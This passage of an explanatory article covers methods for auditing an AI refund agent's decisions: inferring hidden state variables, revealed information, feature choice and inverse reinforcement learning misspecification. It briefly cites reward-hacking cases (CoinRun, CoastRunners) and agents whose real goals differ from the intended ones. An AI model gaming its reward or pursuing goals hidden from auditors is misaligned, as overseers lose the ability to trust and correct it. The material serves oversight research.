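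Both calculations rely on the alert lasting for more than one request. If the fraud team decided the alert status afresh at each request, one status would provide no information about the next, and the tables would have no inverse. An agent that ignored alerts and approved at the average rates could then produce the same log. The auditor can at least detect this problem by testing Hu and Shum's condition on the observed tables.

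If the agent sees a continuous fraud score that changes during the session, and the log contains only approvals and escalations, many different distributions of scores can produce the same log, just as when the score is fixed. This case does not meet Hu and Shum's condition, and they warn that the data may not identify such a model without more structure. That structure could be a formula linking the score to the approval rate, or a continuous recorded variable that responds to the score.

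Hu and Shum illustrate the second option with two versions of Rust's bus model. In one, a continuous hidden variable changes the benefit of keeping an engine but does not affect how far the bus drives. After a replacement, the next mileage reading has the same distribution whatever the hidden value, so it provides no information about that value and the argument fails. In the other, the hidden variable affects mileage directly, as road conditions might, and the assumptions should hold. A fraud score that affects nothing in the log except the agent's decisions resembles the first version.

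The method also fails if the hidden variable evolves independently of everything recorded. For example, it could not detect an alert that changed neither the agent's decisions nor the customer's requests. This limitation matters little to the auditor, because a variable that doesn't affect the agent's action probabilities is not one of its state variables.

The need to know the order can be a more serious obstacle, because an auditor who does not know what is missing from the log may have no reason to think that it always pushes approvals in one direction. Higgins and Jochmans (2025), in *Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables*, prove that four consecutive observations can be enough to determine the probabilities, up to a relabelling of the hidden values, without naming those values in advance. Their result requires the process to stay the same over time, but it applies to both many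 short runs and a single long, stationary one.

### Estimating the hidden values

Analysts rarely invert these tables in practice, because sampling errors in small cells can distort the result badly. They more often look for the model that makes the whole log most likely, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Guess the action probabilities and the chances that the hidden value changes.
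2. Use the guess to calculate the probability of each hidden value at every step of every run.
3. Re-estimate the action probabilities and the chances of change, with these probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Later decisions help reveal earlier hidden values. In the alert example, suppose the agent approves the first request and escalates the next two. The chance that an alert applied at the third request is then 96%. If the agent approves the fourth request, that chance falls to 83%.

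Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, combined this procedure with the estimation of payoffs from choice probabilities. Their method allows the hidden variable to stay fixed or follow a Markov chain. In many models it also avoids solving the agent's whole planning problem, because the difference in future value between two actions depends on only a few choice probabilities. It performed well in simulations, in both speed and precision. However, the procedure can settle on estimates that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Higgins and Jochmans started it from a range of guesses.

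Other methods simulate the hidden variable. A particle filter, for example, generates many possible sequences of alerts and gives more weight to those that fit the agent's decisions. It can handle continuous variables but needs a formula for how they change.

Recent work has mainly made larger models practical. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use a technique from reinforcement learning that estimates future values directly from successive steps in the data. It needs no model of how situations change, but it allows only for permanent hidden differences. *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (2026) covers a game between firms that all observe a changing condition the researchers cannot see. Identification is still necessary with a faster algorithm, because if two models produce the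 same log, the algorithm may return whichever it finds first.

### Agents with long transcripts

A language model's weights normally stay the same during a run, so anything the agent remembers has to reach it again as input, including the transcript, any notes it has kept and its search results. If the log holds the complete input at every step, it contains every changing variable, and the auditor does not need Hu and Shum's method. However, long transcripts almost never repeat, so the auditor has to summarise them before comparing decisions.

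A strict behavioural audit can accidentally create a hidden variable by excluding the agent's written reasoning. If the software feeds that reasoning back to the agent at later steps, the agent may be using information that is missing from the auditor's record.

When part of the input is missing, a long context undermines several of the assumptions. An alert usually stays in the transcript after the fraud team withdraws it, and the agent may treat a customer with a withdrawn alert more warily than one who never had an alert. The previous status then affects the current decision directly, which violates limited feedback. The auditor could redefine the hidden variable as the whole sequence of alerts so far, but after ten requests this has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, and Hu and Shum's argument requires the record to have at least as many distinguishable values.

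Stationarity is also doubtful, since the same request may have a different effect at the start of a transcript than after 50,000 words. The auditor would then need five periods and a separate calculation for each position in the session. Unlike fraud scores, missing text also generally has no natural order. If the agent carries notes from one session to the next, the sessions are not independent.

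The condition on variation may be easier to meet, because these agents produce much more than a yes or no. The length of a reply, the choice of tool and the time spent checking an account could all provide information about a missing alert. But more detailed records leave fewer observations in each cell.

The first-order assumption is the hardest to defend, because a model that reads its whole transcript can respond to any of its earlier decisions. As with the fixed flag, an agent that responds to its earlier decisions could produce the same log without ever receiving an alert.

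## Can assuming that the agent pursues a known goal reveal what it knows?

Suppose half of a shop's refund requests are fraudulent, and its agent approves 90% of the honest requests and 10% of the fraudulent ones. An agent that used only facts unrelated to fraud could not do this. If s stands for everything the agent conditions on, the gap between its two approval rates is

P(approve | honest) − P(approve | fraudulent) = Σₛ π(approve | s) [P(s | honest) − P(s | fraudulent)]

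If s had the same distribution among honest and fraudulent requests, every term in brackets would be zero. The gap is 80 percentage points, so the agent must condition on something that carries information about fraud.

The same equation can rule out particular explanations. Suppose customers attach a receipt to 80% of honest requests and 40% of fraudulent ones. An agent that relied only on receipts could achieve a gap of at most 40 points, by approving every request with a receipt and no others. This agent's gap is larger, so it must use something else. The wording of the request, the age of the account or a list of known fraudsters could all produce the same two rates.

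This argument requires no assumption about the agent's goal, but the auditor has to know which requests were fraudulent, including those the agent escalated. If the log contains only decisions, an assumption about the agent's goal can make up for some of the missing data.

### From an approval rate to information

Suppose the auditor knows that half the requests are fraudulent and that the agent approves half, but not which ones. Suppose also that the agent gains 1 point for approving an honest request, loses 3 for approving a fraudulent one, gets nothing for escalating, and tries to maximise its score. If the agent could not distinguish between requests, it would lose an average of 1 point per approval, so it would escalate everything. Since it approves half, it must know something about which requests are fraudulent.

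The auditor can also work out how much the agent must know. Approving a group of requests serves the agent's goal only if at most a quarter of them are fraudulent. The agent approves 50% of all requests, so requests that are both fraudulent and approved make up at most 12.5% of the total. Since half of all requests are fraudulent, the agent approves at most 25% of fraudulent requests and at least 75% of honest ones.

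Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed Information*, set out the general version of this argument. An information structure is a rule that gives the probability of each signal the agent might receive in each state of the world, such as "honest" or "fraudulent". The agent's choices are consistent with a goal if at least one information structure would make them optimal. There are infinitely many information structures, but the analyst does not have to search through them. It is enough to find a joint distribution m(a, ω) of actions and states that meets three conditions, where u(a, ω) is the payoff from action a in state ω:

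1. Σ_ω m(a, ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for all actions a and b. On the occasions when the agent takes action a, no other action would do better on average.
2. Σₐ m(a, ω) equals the probability that the agent assigned to state ω before it received any signal (its prior).
3. Σ_ω m(a, ω) equals the observed rate of action a.

Doval and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states and actions, these conditions reduce to a finite list of inequalities. In the refund example there are two. If h is the share of honest requests and q is the approval rate, the choices are consistent with the goal when

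4h − 3 ≤ q ≤ 4h/3

If half the requests are honest, an agent with this goal cannot approve more than two thirds of all requests, whatever it knows. An auditor who does not know the honest share, h, can use the same inequalities to bound it from the approval rate. An approval rate of 50% implies that h is between 37.5% and 87.5%, provided the agent is right about how common fraud is.

These conclusions depend on the payoffs. If approving a fraudulent request lost the agent exactly 1 point, an uninformed agent would be indifferent between approving and escalating, and might approve half the requests at random. Doval and colleagues point out that an analyst who can choose both the payoffs and the prior can always make the agent indifferent, so any choices are consistent with knowing nothing. A rough idea of the payoffs can still be useful. If the auditor knows only that the loss is between 2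 and 4 points, the agent must approve at least 67% of honest requests and at most 33% of fraudulent ones.

Economists also use these conditions to learn about preferences without assuming exactly what people know. *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information* (Gualdani and Sinha, 2020) applies this approach to survey data on the 2017 UK general election. It assumes that voters knew how far they were from each party on a few prominent issues, but assumes nothing about what they knew of other matters, such as the candidates' qualities. For each possible set of preferences, a linear program checks whether any information structure could have produced the votes. Several conclusions that followed from assuming voters knew everything or nothing about these other matters were no longer clear without that assumption. In simulations, a wrong assumption about information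 could lead to estimates far from the true preferences.

### Chilean exporters

These methods show how much an agent must know, but an auditor usually wants to know about a particular variable. Dickstein and Morales (2018) developed a test for this in *What Do Exporters Know?*. A firm must pay a fixed cost to enter a foreign market, so it needs to forecast its revenue there. They assumed that a firm enters if it expects to make a profit, and asked which facts go into its forecast. They combined Chilean customs records with a survey of manufacturers for 1995 to 2005, covering 266 chemical firms and 372 food firms.

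The test assumes that firms have rational expectations, meaning that a firm's forecasts may be wrong, but its errors average zero across cases that looked the same to the firm. For example, if firms knew Chile's total exports to each country in the previous year, they would not systematically underestimate their revenue in countries with high totals.

Let p be the probability that a firm with a given revenue forecast enters the market, for some guess at the fixed costs, and let d be 1 if it enters and 0 if it does not. If the guess is right, then

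E[(1 − d) p/(1 − p) − d] = 0

because the firm stays out with probability 1 − p, and (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) − p = 0. Researchers cannot see the forecast, but they can estimate the revenue that each firm actually earned or would have earned. Dickstein and Morales used this figure instead. It varies around the forecast, and the odds p/(1 − p) rise faster and faster as revenue increases, so the variation raises the average. For example, if a good year's revenue implies odds of 2 and a bad year's implies odds of ½, the average is 1.25, although the odds at the forecast itself are about 1. The equation therefore becomes an inequality:

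E[(1 − d) p/(1 − p) − d | Z] ≥ 0

for any variables Z that the firm knew. This is called a moment inequality. A second one reverses the roles of entering and staying out, and a further pair compares profits. Together they narrow the fixed costs to a range.

To test whether firms knew Z, Dickstein and Morales look for fixed costs that satisfy all the inequalities at every value of Z. If there are none, then either firms did not know Z or some other part of the model is wrong. They run the test for several variables while keeping the rest of the model the same, which makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

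The tests could not reject the hypothesis that firms knew at least three things: the distance to each country, Chile's exports there in the previous year and their own domestic sales in that year. They did reject the hypothesis that firms could predict their revenue perfectly. Further tests added a measure of how favourable each foreign market had been in the previous year. These never rejected the hypothesis that large firms knew this measure too, even for those that had not exported to the country in that year. For small firms, six of the eight tests rejected it.

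The estimated costs depended heavily on what firms were assumed to know. For chemical firms entering the Argentine market, the estimate averaged $868,000 if they had perfect foresight, about $349,000 if they knew exactly the three basic facts, and between $79,500 and $102,600 if they knew at least those facts.

An auditor who knows which requests were fraudulent could run a simpler version of this test on the refund agent, using the payoffs above. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent approves 450 honest ones and 50 fraudulent ones. Suppose 50 of the 500 approved requests came from customers who had previously disputed a card payment, and 20 of those 50 were fraudulent. If the agent had escalated these customers' requests instead, it would have avoided losing 60 points and given up only 30. It therefore either did not take disputes into account or had a different goal.

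If only 5 of the 50 had been fraudulent, the agent would have passed the test, but it might still have ignored disputes because it had better information that made them redundant. A variable can also pass because it does not help to predict the outcome, so Dickstein and Morales first checked that each of their variables predicted revenue. The test can show that an agent fails to use a variable, but not that the variable is one of the agent's state variables.

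### What people foresee and what surprises them

A related test can show that an agent knows more than the auditor supposed. *Separating uncertainty from heterogeneity in life cycle earnings* (Cunha, Heckman and Navarro, 2005) examines how much of the variation in the financial return to college is foreseeable when students decide whether to go. Earnings vary widely among people who look alike in the data, but students may know things about themselves that the data leave out.

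The researcher proposes a list of facts that students might know, uses it to forecast each student's gain from college, and subtracts the forecast from the actual gain. If the list is complete, the remainder is a surprise to the student and cannot have influenced the decision to attend. If the remainder helps predict who went to college, students must have known something missing from the list. Cunha and colleagues estimated that students could foresee about 60% of the variability in gains.

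For example, an auditor might suspect that the refund agent relies only on receipts. If so, among requests with a receipt, the approved ones should be no more likely to be honest than the escalated ones. But if the agent still approves 90% of honest requests and 10% of dishonest ones in this group, about 95% of the approved requests are honest, compared with 18% of the escalated ones. In that case, the agent must know much more than whether there is a receipt.

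A list that is too long passes this test, because adding facts that students ignored does not make the remainder any better at predicting their choices. Dickstein and Morales's test can instead pass a list that is too short, so an auditor who uses both tests can look for errors in either direction.

The method requires comparing each student's earnings with and without college, but only one of the two can be observed, so Cunha and colleagues had to estimate the other. A shop that investigates only the refunds it pays has a similar problem, because it never learns how many of the escalated requests were honest.

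The results also depend on what people can do with their knowledge. A student who foresees a large gain but cannot borrow money for the fees may make the same choice as one who doesn't foresee the gain. Similarly, an agent may recognise that a request is honest but lack permission to approve it. The auditor would then find no sign of this knowledge in the agent's decisions, although the agent might use it if it had permission.

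### Goals and rationality

All these inferences from a goal assume that the agent pursues it reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour cannot establish both the goal and how well the agent pursues it. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward. In particular, the same policy could come from:

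- an agent that does what it does whatever the reward
- an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, where the reward is 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else
- an agent with the opposite reward that always takes the worst action

Many rewards can explain the same choices, even if the agent is rational. Watching the agent in enough different environments can remove much of that ambiguity if we know it is rational, but may not help if we're unsure.

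Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation in the list is only slightly longer than a description of the policy. A realistic account of a person's goals and mistakes is probably longer, because it has to specify how the person errs in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

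The objection weakens claims about goals more than claims about information. An agent that approves 90% of honest requests and 10% of fraudulent ones might want to prevent fraud, or it might want to help fraudsters and always choose the worst way to do it. Either way, the two approval rates are enough to infer that it needs information about fraud.

The inference from the 50% approval rate is more vulnerable, since an agent that does not care about its score could approve half the requests at random. But the auditor doesn't have to assume perfect rationality, and could instead assume that the agent scores at most 0.1 points less per request received than it would by escalating them all. The agent must then approve at least 70% of honest requests and at most 30% of fraudulent ones, instead of 75% and 25%. The bounds become uninformative only when this allowance reaches 0.5 points, the average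 loss from deciding by coin toss.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree about others' goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. The methods above make such assumptions explicit. Dickstein and Morales, for example, assume that firms seek profit and that their forecasting errors average out, but do not need to know everything the firms know.

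### Two agents with the same information

An auditor who does not know an agent's exact payoffs can sometimes compare it with another agent. Deb and Renou (2021) consider people who make the same kind of yes-or-no decision from the same evidence. They all want to choose correctly but may differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake. Each person then says yes when the shared estimate of the probability that yes is correct passes a personal threshold, so someone with a lower threshold says yes in every case where someone with a higher one does. If one person says yes and the other no in one case, and they swap answers in another, the model is wrong.

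In their example, two employers read the same applications from three men and three women. Employer 1 invites the first two men and the third woman, while Employer 2 invites the first man and the last two women. Because only Employer 1 invites the second man and only Employer 2 invites the second woman, a single threshold for each employer cannot explain the decisions, but separate thresholds for men and women can. This suggests that at least one employer applies different standards to men and women, and the researcher can infer this without knowing how good any of the applicants were.

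An auditor can give two AI agents identical files but cannot be sure that they draw the same information from them. Deb and Renou note that any pattern of choices can be explained if each person may have private information. A reversal between two refund agents might therefore mean that one reads something the other ignores. The agents' choices are partly random, so single decisions could be reversed by chance, and the auditor would need to run each file several times and compare approval probabilities.

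### When is an AI agent's goal known?

The easiest cases are tasks with an explicit score. In chess, as Rawat and Rust note, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But even here the auditor has to assume that the agent is trying to win. An agent told to let a beginner win might seem to miss threats that it could see.

The training reward is not always a reliable guide to an agent's goal. For example, the CoinRun agent earned its training reward by reaching a coin, but in tests it usually ran past the coin. An auditor who assumed that its goal was to reach the coin might wrongly conclude that it could not locate the coin, and expect it to reach the coin more often if the coin were easier to see.

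In other cases the reward explains the behaviour, but the developers' intentions do not. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that scored highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. If the auditor assumed the goal was to finish the race, the agent would seem not to know the route.

Agents built on language models usually go through several kinds of training and then receive written instructions, so it may be unclear which reward, if any, describes their goal. The auditor can try to measure the goal instead of assuming it. For example, the auditor could give the refund agent requests labelled with different probabilities of fraud and see at what probability it stops approving them. An agent with the payoffs above would stop at 25%. The auditor could then use the measured payoffs to infer what the agent knows about ordinary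 requests, provided the agent believes the labels and makes the same trade-off without them. These conditions may not hold. When Abels and colleagues measured language models' preferences in separate tests, the results did not match how the models played in games.

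## What does the auditor's list of features rule out in advance?

Before estimating approval rates, an auditor has to choose which facts to record about each situation, such as the customer's region, the refund amount and the number of earlier requests. This list is the auditor's feature vocabulary. It rules out some findings before the auditor sees any decisions, because the auditor can distinguish situations only by the facts on the list.

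### Histories and cells

Formally, a feature vocabulary is a function F. It takes the full history h, meaning everything the agent has received up to the moment of choice, and returns a cell F(h), which is one combination of feature values. If region is the only feature, there are just two cells, however varied the requests are. For each cell k, the auditor can estimate

P(a | k) = Σₕ π(a | h) P(h | k)

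where the sum runs over the histories in that cell. The result is the average of the policy within the cell. The auditor has already met this kind of average in incomplete logs, but here it also covers facts that are in the log and that the auditor chose not to use.

The policy π depends on the agent, but the weights P(h | k) depend on which customers turned up. Different customers can therefore change the rate in a cell even if the agent stays the same.

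If the agent treats all histories that match on every listed feature alike, the auditor loses nothing by averaging its behaviour over them. Otherwise, even with unlimited data, the auditor would learn the exact average but nothing about the differences between those histories. These differences look like randomness if they are unrelated to the listed features, but if they are related, the auditor attributes them to the wrong feature.

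*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which choices based on an unrecorded variable look like mistakes. Doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using a standard method may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors chose badly a quarter of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors having chosen well every time. Which explanation the analyst prefers depends on whether they trust the records or the doctors more.

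### The refund agent without its flag

Suppose the auditor of the refund agent lists region but not the flag, and has one decision from each session. The approval rates are the familiar 78% and 42%, which are averages over customers with and without the flag:

North: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

South: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42

The auditor reports that region has a 36-point effect on an agent that ignores region. The flag raises the approval rate by 60 points, and the share of sessions with the flag on is 60 points higher in the north, which produces a gap of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 points. With 5,000 sessions from each region, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.8 points. With 500,000 from each, it falls to about 0.18 points, so more data makes the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

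Part of the flag's effect also looks like noise. The variance of a yes-or-no decision with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.172 in the north. The agent's own randomness accounts for 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.114 of this, and the flag accounts for the remaining third.

As noted earlier, an agent that ignores the flag could produce the same log, here by approving 78% of northern requests and 42% of southern ones. But this second agent and the refund agent would respond differently if the shop reassigned the flags:

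| Share of customers with the flag | Refund agent: north | Refund agent: south | Second agent: north | Second agent: south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in the north, 20% in the south | 78% | 42% | 78% | 42% |
| 50% in both | 60% | 60% | 78% | 42% |
| 20% in the north, 80% in the south | 42% | 78% | 78% | 42% |

Customers face the 36-point gap whichever agent the shop has. But the shop could not close the gap by hiding the region from the refund agent, because that agent never used the region. The shop would have to look at how customers get the flag. As we saw, an auditor with several decisions per session could tell the two agents apart.

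Leaving out the flag can also hide a real effect of region. Suppose that in the north, a third agent approves 60% of flagged requests and no unflagged ones, while in the south it approves 96% of flagged requests and 36% of unflagged ones. Its overall approval rate is 48% in both regions, so region seems to make no difference. Yet among customers with the same flag status, its approval rate is 36 percentage points higher in the south.

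### On the list but still excluded

An auditor can miss the effect of a listed variable by recording it too coarsely. Suppose the log gives the payment method only as "card" or "other", and "other" is split equally between bank transfers and gift cards. The agent approves 50% of requests from customers who paid by card, 90% from those who paid by bank transfer and 10% from those who used gift cards. Approval is 50% in both recorded categories, so the auditor concludes that the agent ignores the payment method. If gift cards rise to three quarters of "other" in December, approval in that category falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%. The agent will seem to have become stricter, although its policy has not changed.

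The statistical model can also exclude an interaction between two variables that the auditor recorded perfectly. Suppose an agent approves 90% of requests from flagged northerners and unflagged southerners, and 30% of the rest. With the shop's usual mix of customers, its approval rates are:

| | Flag on | Flag off | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 3,900 of 5,000 (78%) |
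| South | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 3,900 of 5,000 (78%) |
| Both regions | 3,900 of 5,000 (78%) | 3,900 of 5,000 (78%) | 7,800 of 10,000 (78%) |

A logistic regression with one term for the flag and one for region gives each term a coefficient of zero and predicts 78% for every customer. The auditor would report that the agent uses neither variable, when it uses both.

Some of these exclusions take more work to fix than others. An auditor can find the interaction in the existing log by adding a term for the combination of flag and region, or by reading the four cells. Separating gift cards from bank transfers requires the original payment records, which the shop may not have kept. If nobody recorded the flag, the auditor needs a new log or some other evidence that something is missing.

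### When the log holds the whole transcript

As we saw with changing variables, a log of everything a language model receives leaves little hidden, which sets these agents apart from people like Harold Zurcher. An auditor should still check for several possible gaps:

- notes or memories that the agent carries over from earlier sessions
- instructions that the vendor adds to the prompt after the software logs it
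- the agent's written reasoning, if the software feeds it back at later steps
- text that the software cut from a long transcript, so that the log contains more than the agent received
- the model version and sampling settings, such as the temperature

Leaving out the model version has the same effect on the averages, even though the version is not a fact that the agent conditions on, since a new version is a new agent. If the vendor switches to a stricter version in the month when southern customers send most of their requests, the agent will seem stricter with southerners.

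If there are no such gaps, the auditor still has to decide how to describe the data. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, every prompt contained the identifier that determined which requests went to human review. An auditor who described the requests by topic, length and tone would have found a review rate of about 1.7% for every combination of these features, just as if GPT-6 Sol had chosen at random.

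The auditor cannot choose a description from the decisions alone, because some description always fits them perfectly. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to divide 20 different transcripts into two groups, and one of them puts all the approvals in one group and all the escalations in the other. The auditor needs some other reason to accept a feature, such as its success in predicting new decisions.

Someone also has to identify the features in the text, and may make mistakes. Suppose an agent approves 90% of polite requests and 30% of rude ones, and half of all requests are polite. The auditor uses another model to label the tone, and 20% of its labels are wrong. Approval is then 78% among requests labelled polite and 42% among those labelled rude. Region gives the same percentages in the refund log because it acts as a label for the flag, and is wrong 20% of the time.

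When an auditor controls for a feature using an inaccurate label, some of the feature's influence remains. Suppose half the requests come from the north and half from the south, 80% of northern requests and 20% of southern ones are polite, and the labelling errors are unrelated to region. Among requests labelled polite, the agent approves 86% from the north and 60% from the south. Region therefore seems to matter even after the auditor controls for labelled tone, although the agent ignores region.

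### Lists that are too long

Each feature an auditor adds to avoid omissions divides the data further. As we saw with twenty yes-or-no features, most cells may soon be empty or nearly so. At the extreme, each transcript is its own cell with a single decision, so every estimated approval rate is either 0% or 100%.

A long list also produces coincidences. Suppose the auditor has ten transcripts and checks 5,000 words. Each word has an even chance of appearing in any transcript, independently of the others. The chance that a given word appears in exactly the transcripts where the agent approved is 1 in 1,024. About five of the words will therefore predict every decision, even if the agent ignores all of them.

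Some features are also functions of others. Suppose the auditor lists the price of an item, the shipping cost and their total, and fits the formula

log-odds of approval = b₀ + b₁ × price + b₂ × shipping + b₃ × total

Adding 1 to b₁ and b₂ and subtracting 1 from b₃ changes none of the predictions, so the data cannot show whether the agent adds up the two costs or reads the total. Software may still return a single answer by dropping one of the three terms or choosing the smallest coefficients, but that answer is not evidence of which one the agent does.

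### Letting the data choose the cells

Economists who want to estimate an agent's reward often have too many states to handle, so they merge similar ones. They might, for example, sort bus engines into mileage bands. Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023), in *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, propose a way to choose which states to merge:

1. Estimate the value of each action in each state with a flexible method, such as a neural network.
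2. Group together the states in which the actions have similar values.
3. Estimate the reward again, treating each group as a single state.

They prove that merging states can cause an error in the estimated reward that remains even with unlimited data. The bound on this error is proportional to the largest difference in action value between any state and the one that represents its group. More groups reduce this error but leave less data for each.

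They tested the method on simulated data from a version of Rust's bus problem, and compared it with the usual practice of merging states that have similar recorded values, such as similar mileages. The mean squared errors in the estimated reward parameters were:

| Number of groups | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged by action value | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
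| Merged by recorded value | 5.254 | 1.569 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The same estimator without any merging had an error of 0.199, so both very coarse and very fine descriptions did worse than those in between. More data did not always reduce the error. With 100 groups, it rose from about 0.0007 with 2,500 observations to about 0.0010 with 10,000.

In another test, Geng and colleagues added a variable that affected neither the reward nor what happened next, and the method merged states that differed only in that variable. The method could therefore help an auditor remove unnecessary features from a list, but it cannot add missing ones, because it only merges states that the record already distinguishes. It also needs data on every action in every group.

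The groups do not exactly match what the agent conditions on. If every action is worth 10 points more in one state than in another, the method may separate the two states even though the agent behaves identically in both. An auditor who wants to find state variables should probably group states by their estimated action probabilities instead.

### Features of the reward

Researchers who want to infer an agent's goal must also choose features. They often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + … + w_d f_d(s, a), and estimate the weights. In one project, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter difficult manoeuvres. Arora and Doshi (2018) write in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the accuracy of such methods depends on whether the features cover every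 aspect of the true reward and keep those aspects distinct.

Several of the methods they describe search for a reward that would lead an agent to the same average feature totals as the log. For some of these methods, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which is a great advantage in large problems. But none of these methods can distinguish agents with the same average totals. If the features are the numbers of approvals in the north and south, the refund agent and the agent that follows region have the same totals and would seem to have the same goal.

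A short list of features can identify a reward that behaviour alone cannot. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies two agents that have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each agent's behaviour leaves one unknown number per state, so two agents in an environment with |S| states leave 2|S| unknowns. Because the agents share a reward, each combination of state and action provides an equation linking these unknowns. The reward is identified, up to a constant, exactly when 2|S| − 1 of these equations are independent, which means that the matrix of equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

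The condition always fails if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose changes depend only on its own past, like the weather. If an agent receives a bonus on sunny days whatever it does, the bonus would not change its decisions in any environment, so an auditor could not detect it however many agents they observed.

Rolland and colleagues simulated firms that decide how much to invest. The firms had 20 possible levels of capital and 20 of productivity, making 400 states, and they could not influence their productivity. Identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the actual rank was 552. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. Suppose d features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (as a total is of price and shipping),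 and no weighted sum of them is constant. Their weights can then be identified if an enlarged matrix has rank 2|S| + d, where |S| is the number of states. The enlarged matrix had the required rank of 803, and the method recovered the true weights.

The additional information came from the list, not from the firms' behaviour. If the firms had also valued high productivity for its own sake, they would have invested in the same way, and the three features would have fitted just as well. The list ruled out that possibility in advance, and no data could have shown the list to be wrong.

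An analyst may be able to predict behaviour without identifying the reward. In the same simulation without the three features, any reward that fitted two firms facing different amounts of volatility also correctly predicted the behaviour of a third firm facing much more volatility.

### Small errors in the model

Even with a perfect list of features, an analyst has to assume something about how the agent turns its reward into actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in this assumption are harmless. If the analyst assumes the softmax formula but the agent follows some other rule, the recovered reward will still have the right optimal policies, provided that the agent takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. If the analyst instead assumes that the agent always acts optimally, no error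 is guaranteed to be harmless. Under any of the standard models, even a slight error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how wrong the recovered reward could be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order, and is at most 1. They proved that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, the point at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

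The earlier example of a spurious bonus for the first escalation shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditor thinks the chance of another request is 91%, when it is really 90%. The auditor recovers a reward with two extra terms, a bonus of 910 points for the first escalation in a session and a penalty of 90 points for every request after it. At 91%, there would be 10.1 more requests on average, so the penalties would total 910 points and cancel the bonus. This reward therefore fits the log perfectly. But at the true 90%, there are only nine more requests on average and the penalties total 810 points, so an agent pursuing this reward would gain 100 points from its first escalation and would escalate at once, whatever the flag.

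The auditor could rule out this reward by leaving earlier escalations off the list of reward features. That would be right for the refund agent, but the analysis would start from a false assumption if another agent's reward did depend on earlier escalations.

These theorems describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about which actions were available to the agent can be catastrophic.

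The theorems take the list of states as given, so they do not directly cover a missing feature. But a missing feature can easily make the transition probabilities wrong, because the chance of moving from one cell to another is also an average over the features the list leaves out. This caused the problem in the earlier example of angry customers.

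## How can an auditor find a feature that was not on the list?

An auditor whose list of features may be incomplete has to notice that a feature is missing, work out which decisions it affects, and name it. The auditor can do the first two steps without naming the feature.

Suppose the refund agent's transcripts mention the flag, but the auditor has listed only the region. The agent approves 60% of requests, so the variance of its decisions is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Region moves the approval rate 18 points either side of 60% and so accounts for 0.18² / 0.24 = 13.5% of that variance. The flag moves it 30 points either way and accounts for 0.3² / 0.24 = 37.5%. The auditor could train a flexible program, such as a neural network, to predict each decision from the transcript up to that point. If the agent used only region, nothing else in the transcript could improve the prediction. So if the program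 predicts decisions in new sessions better than region does, the agent uses something that is not on the list.

A program's failure to do better is weaker evidence, because the program may have missed the pattern. No program can find the flag if the transcripts omit it, but several decisions per session can still reveal that something is missing, as the rank test showed. Minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning, a 2026 method, also estimates how much is missing and where it matters.

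### The smallest adjustment that explains the decisions

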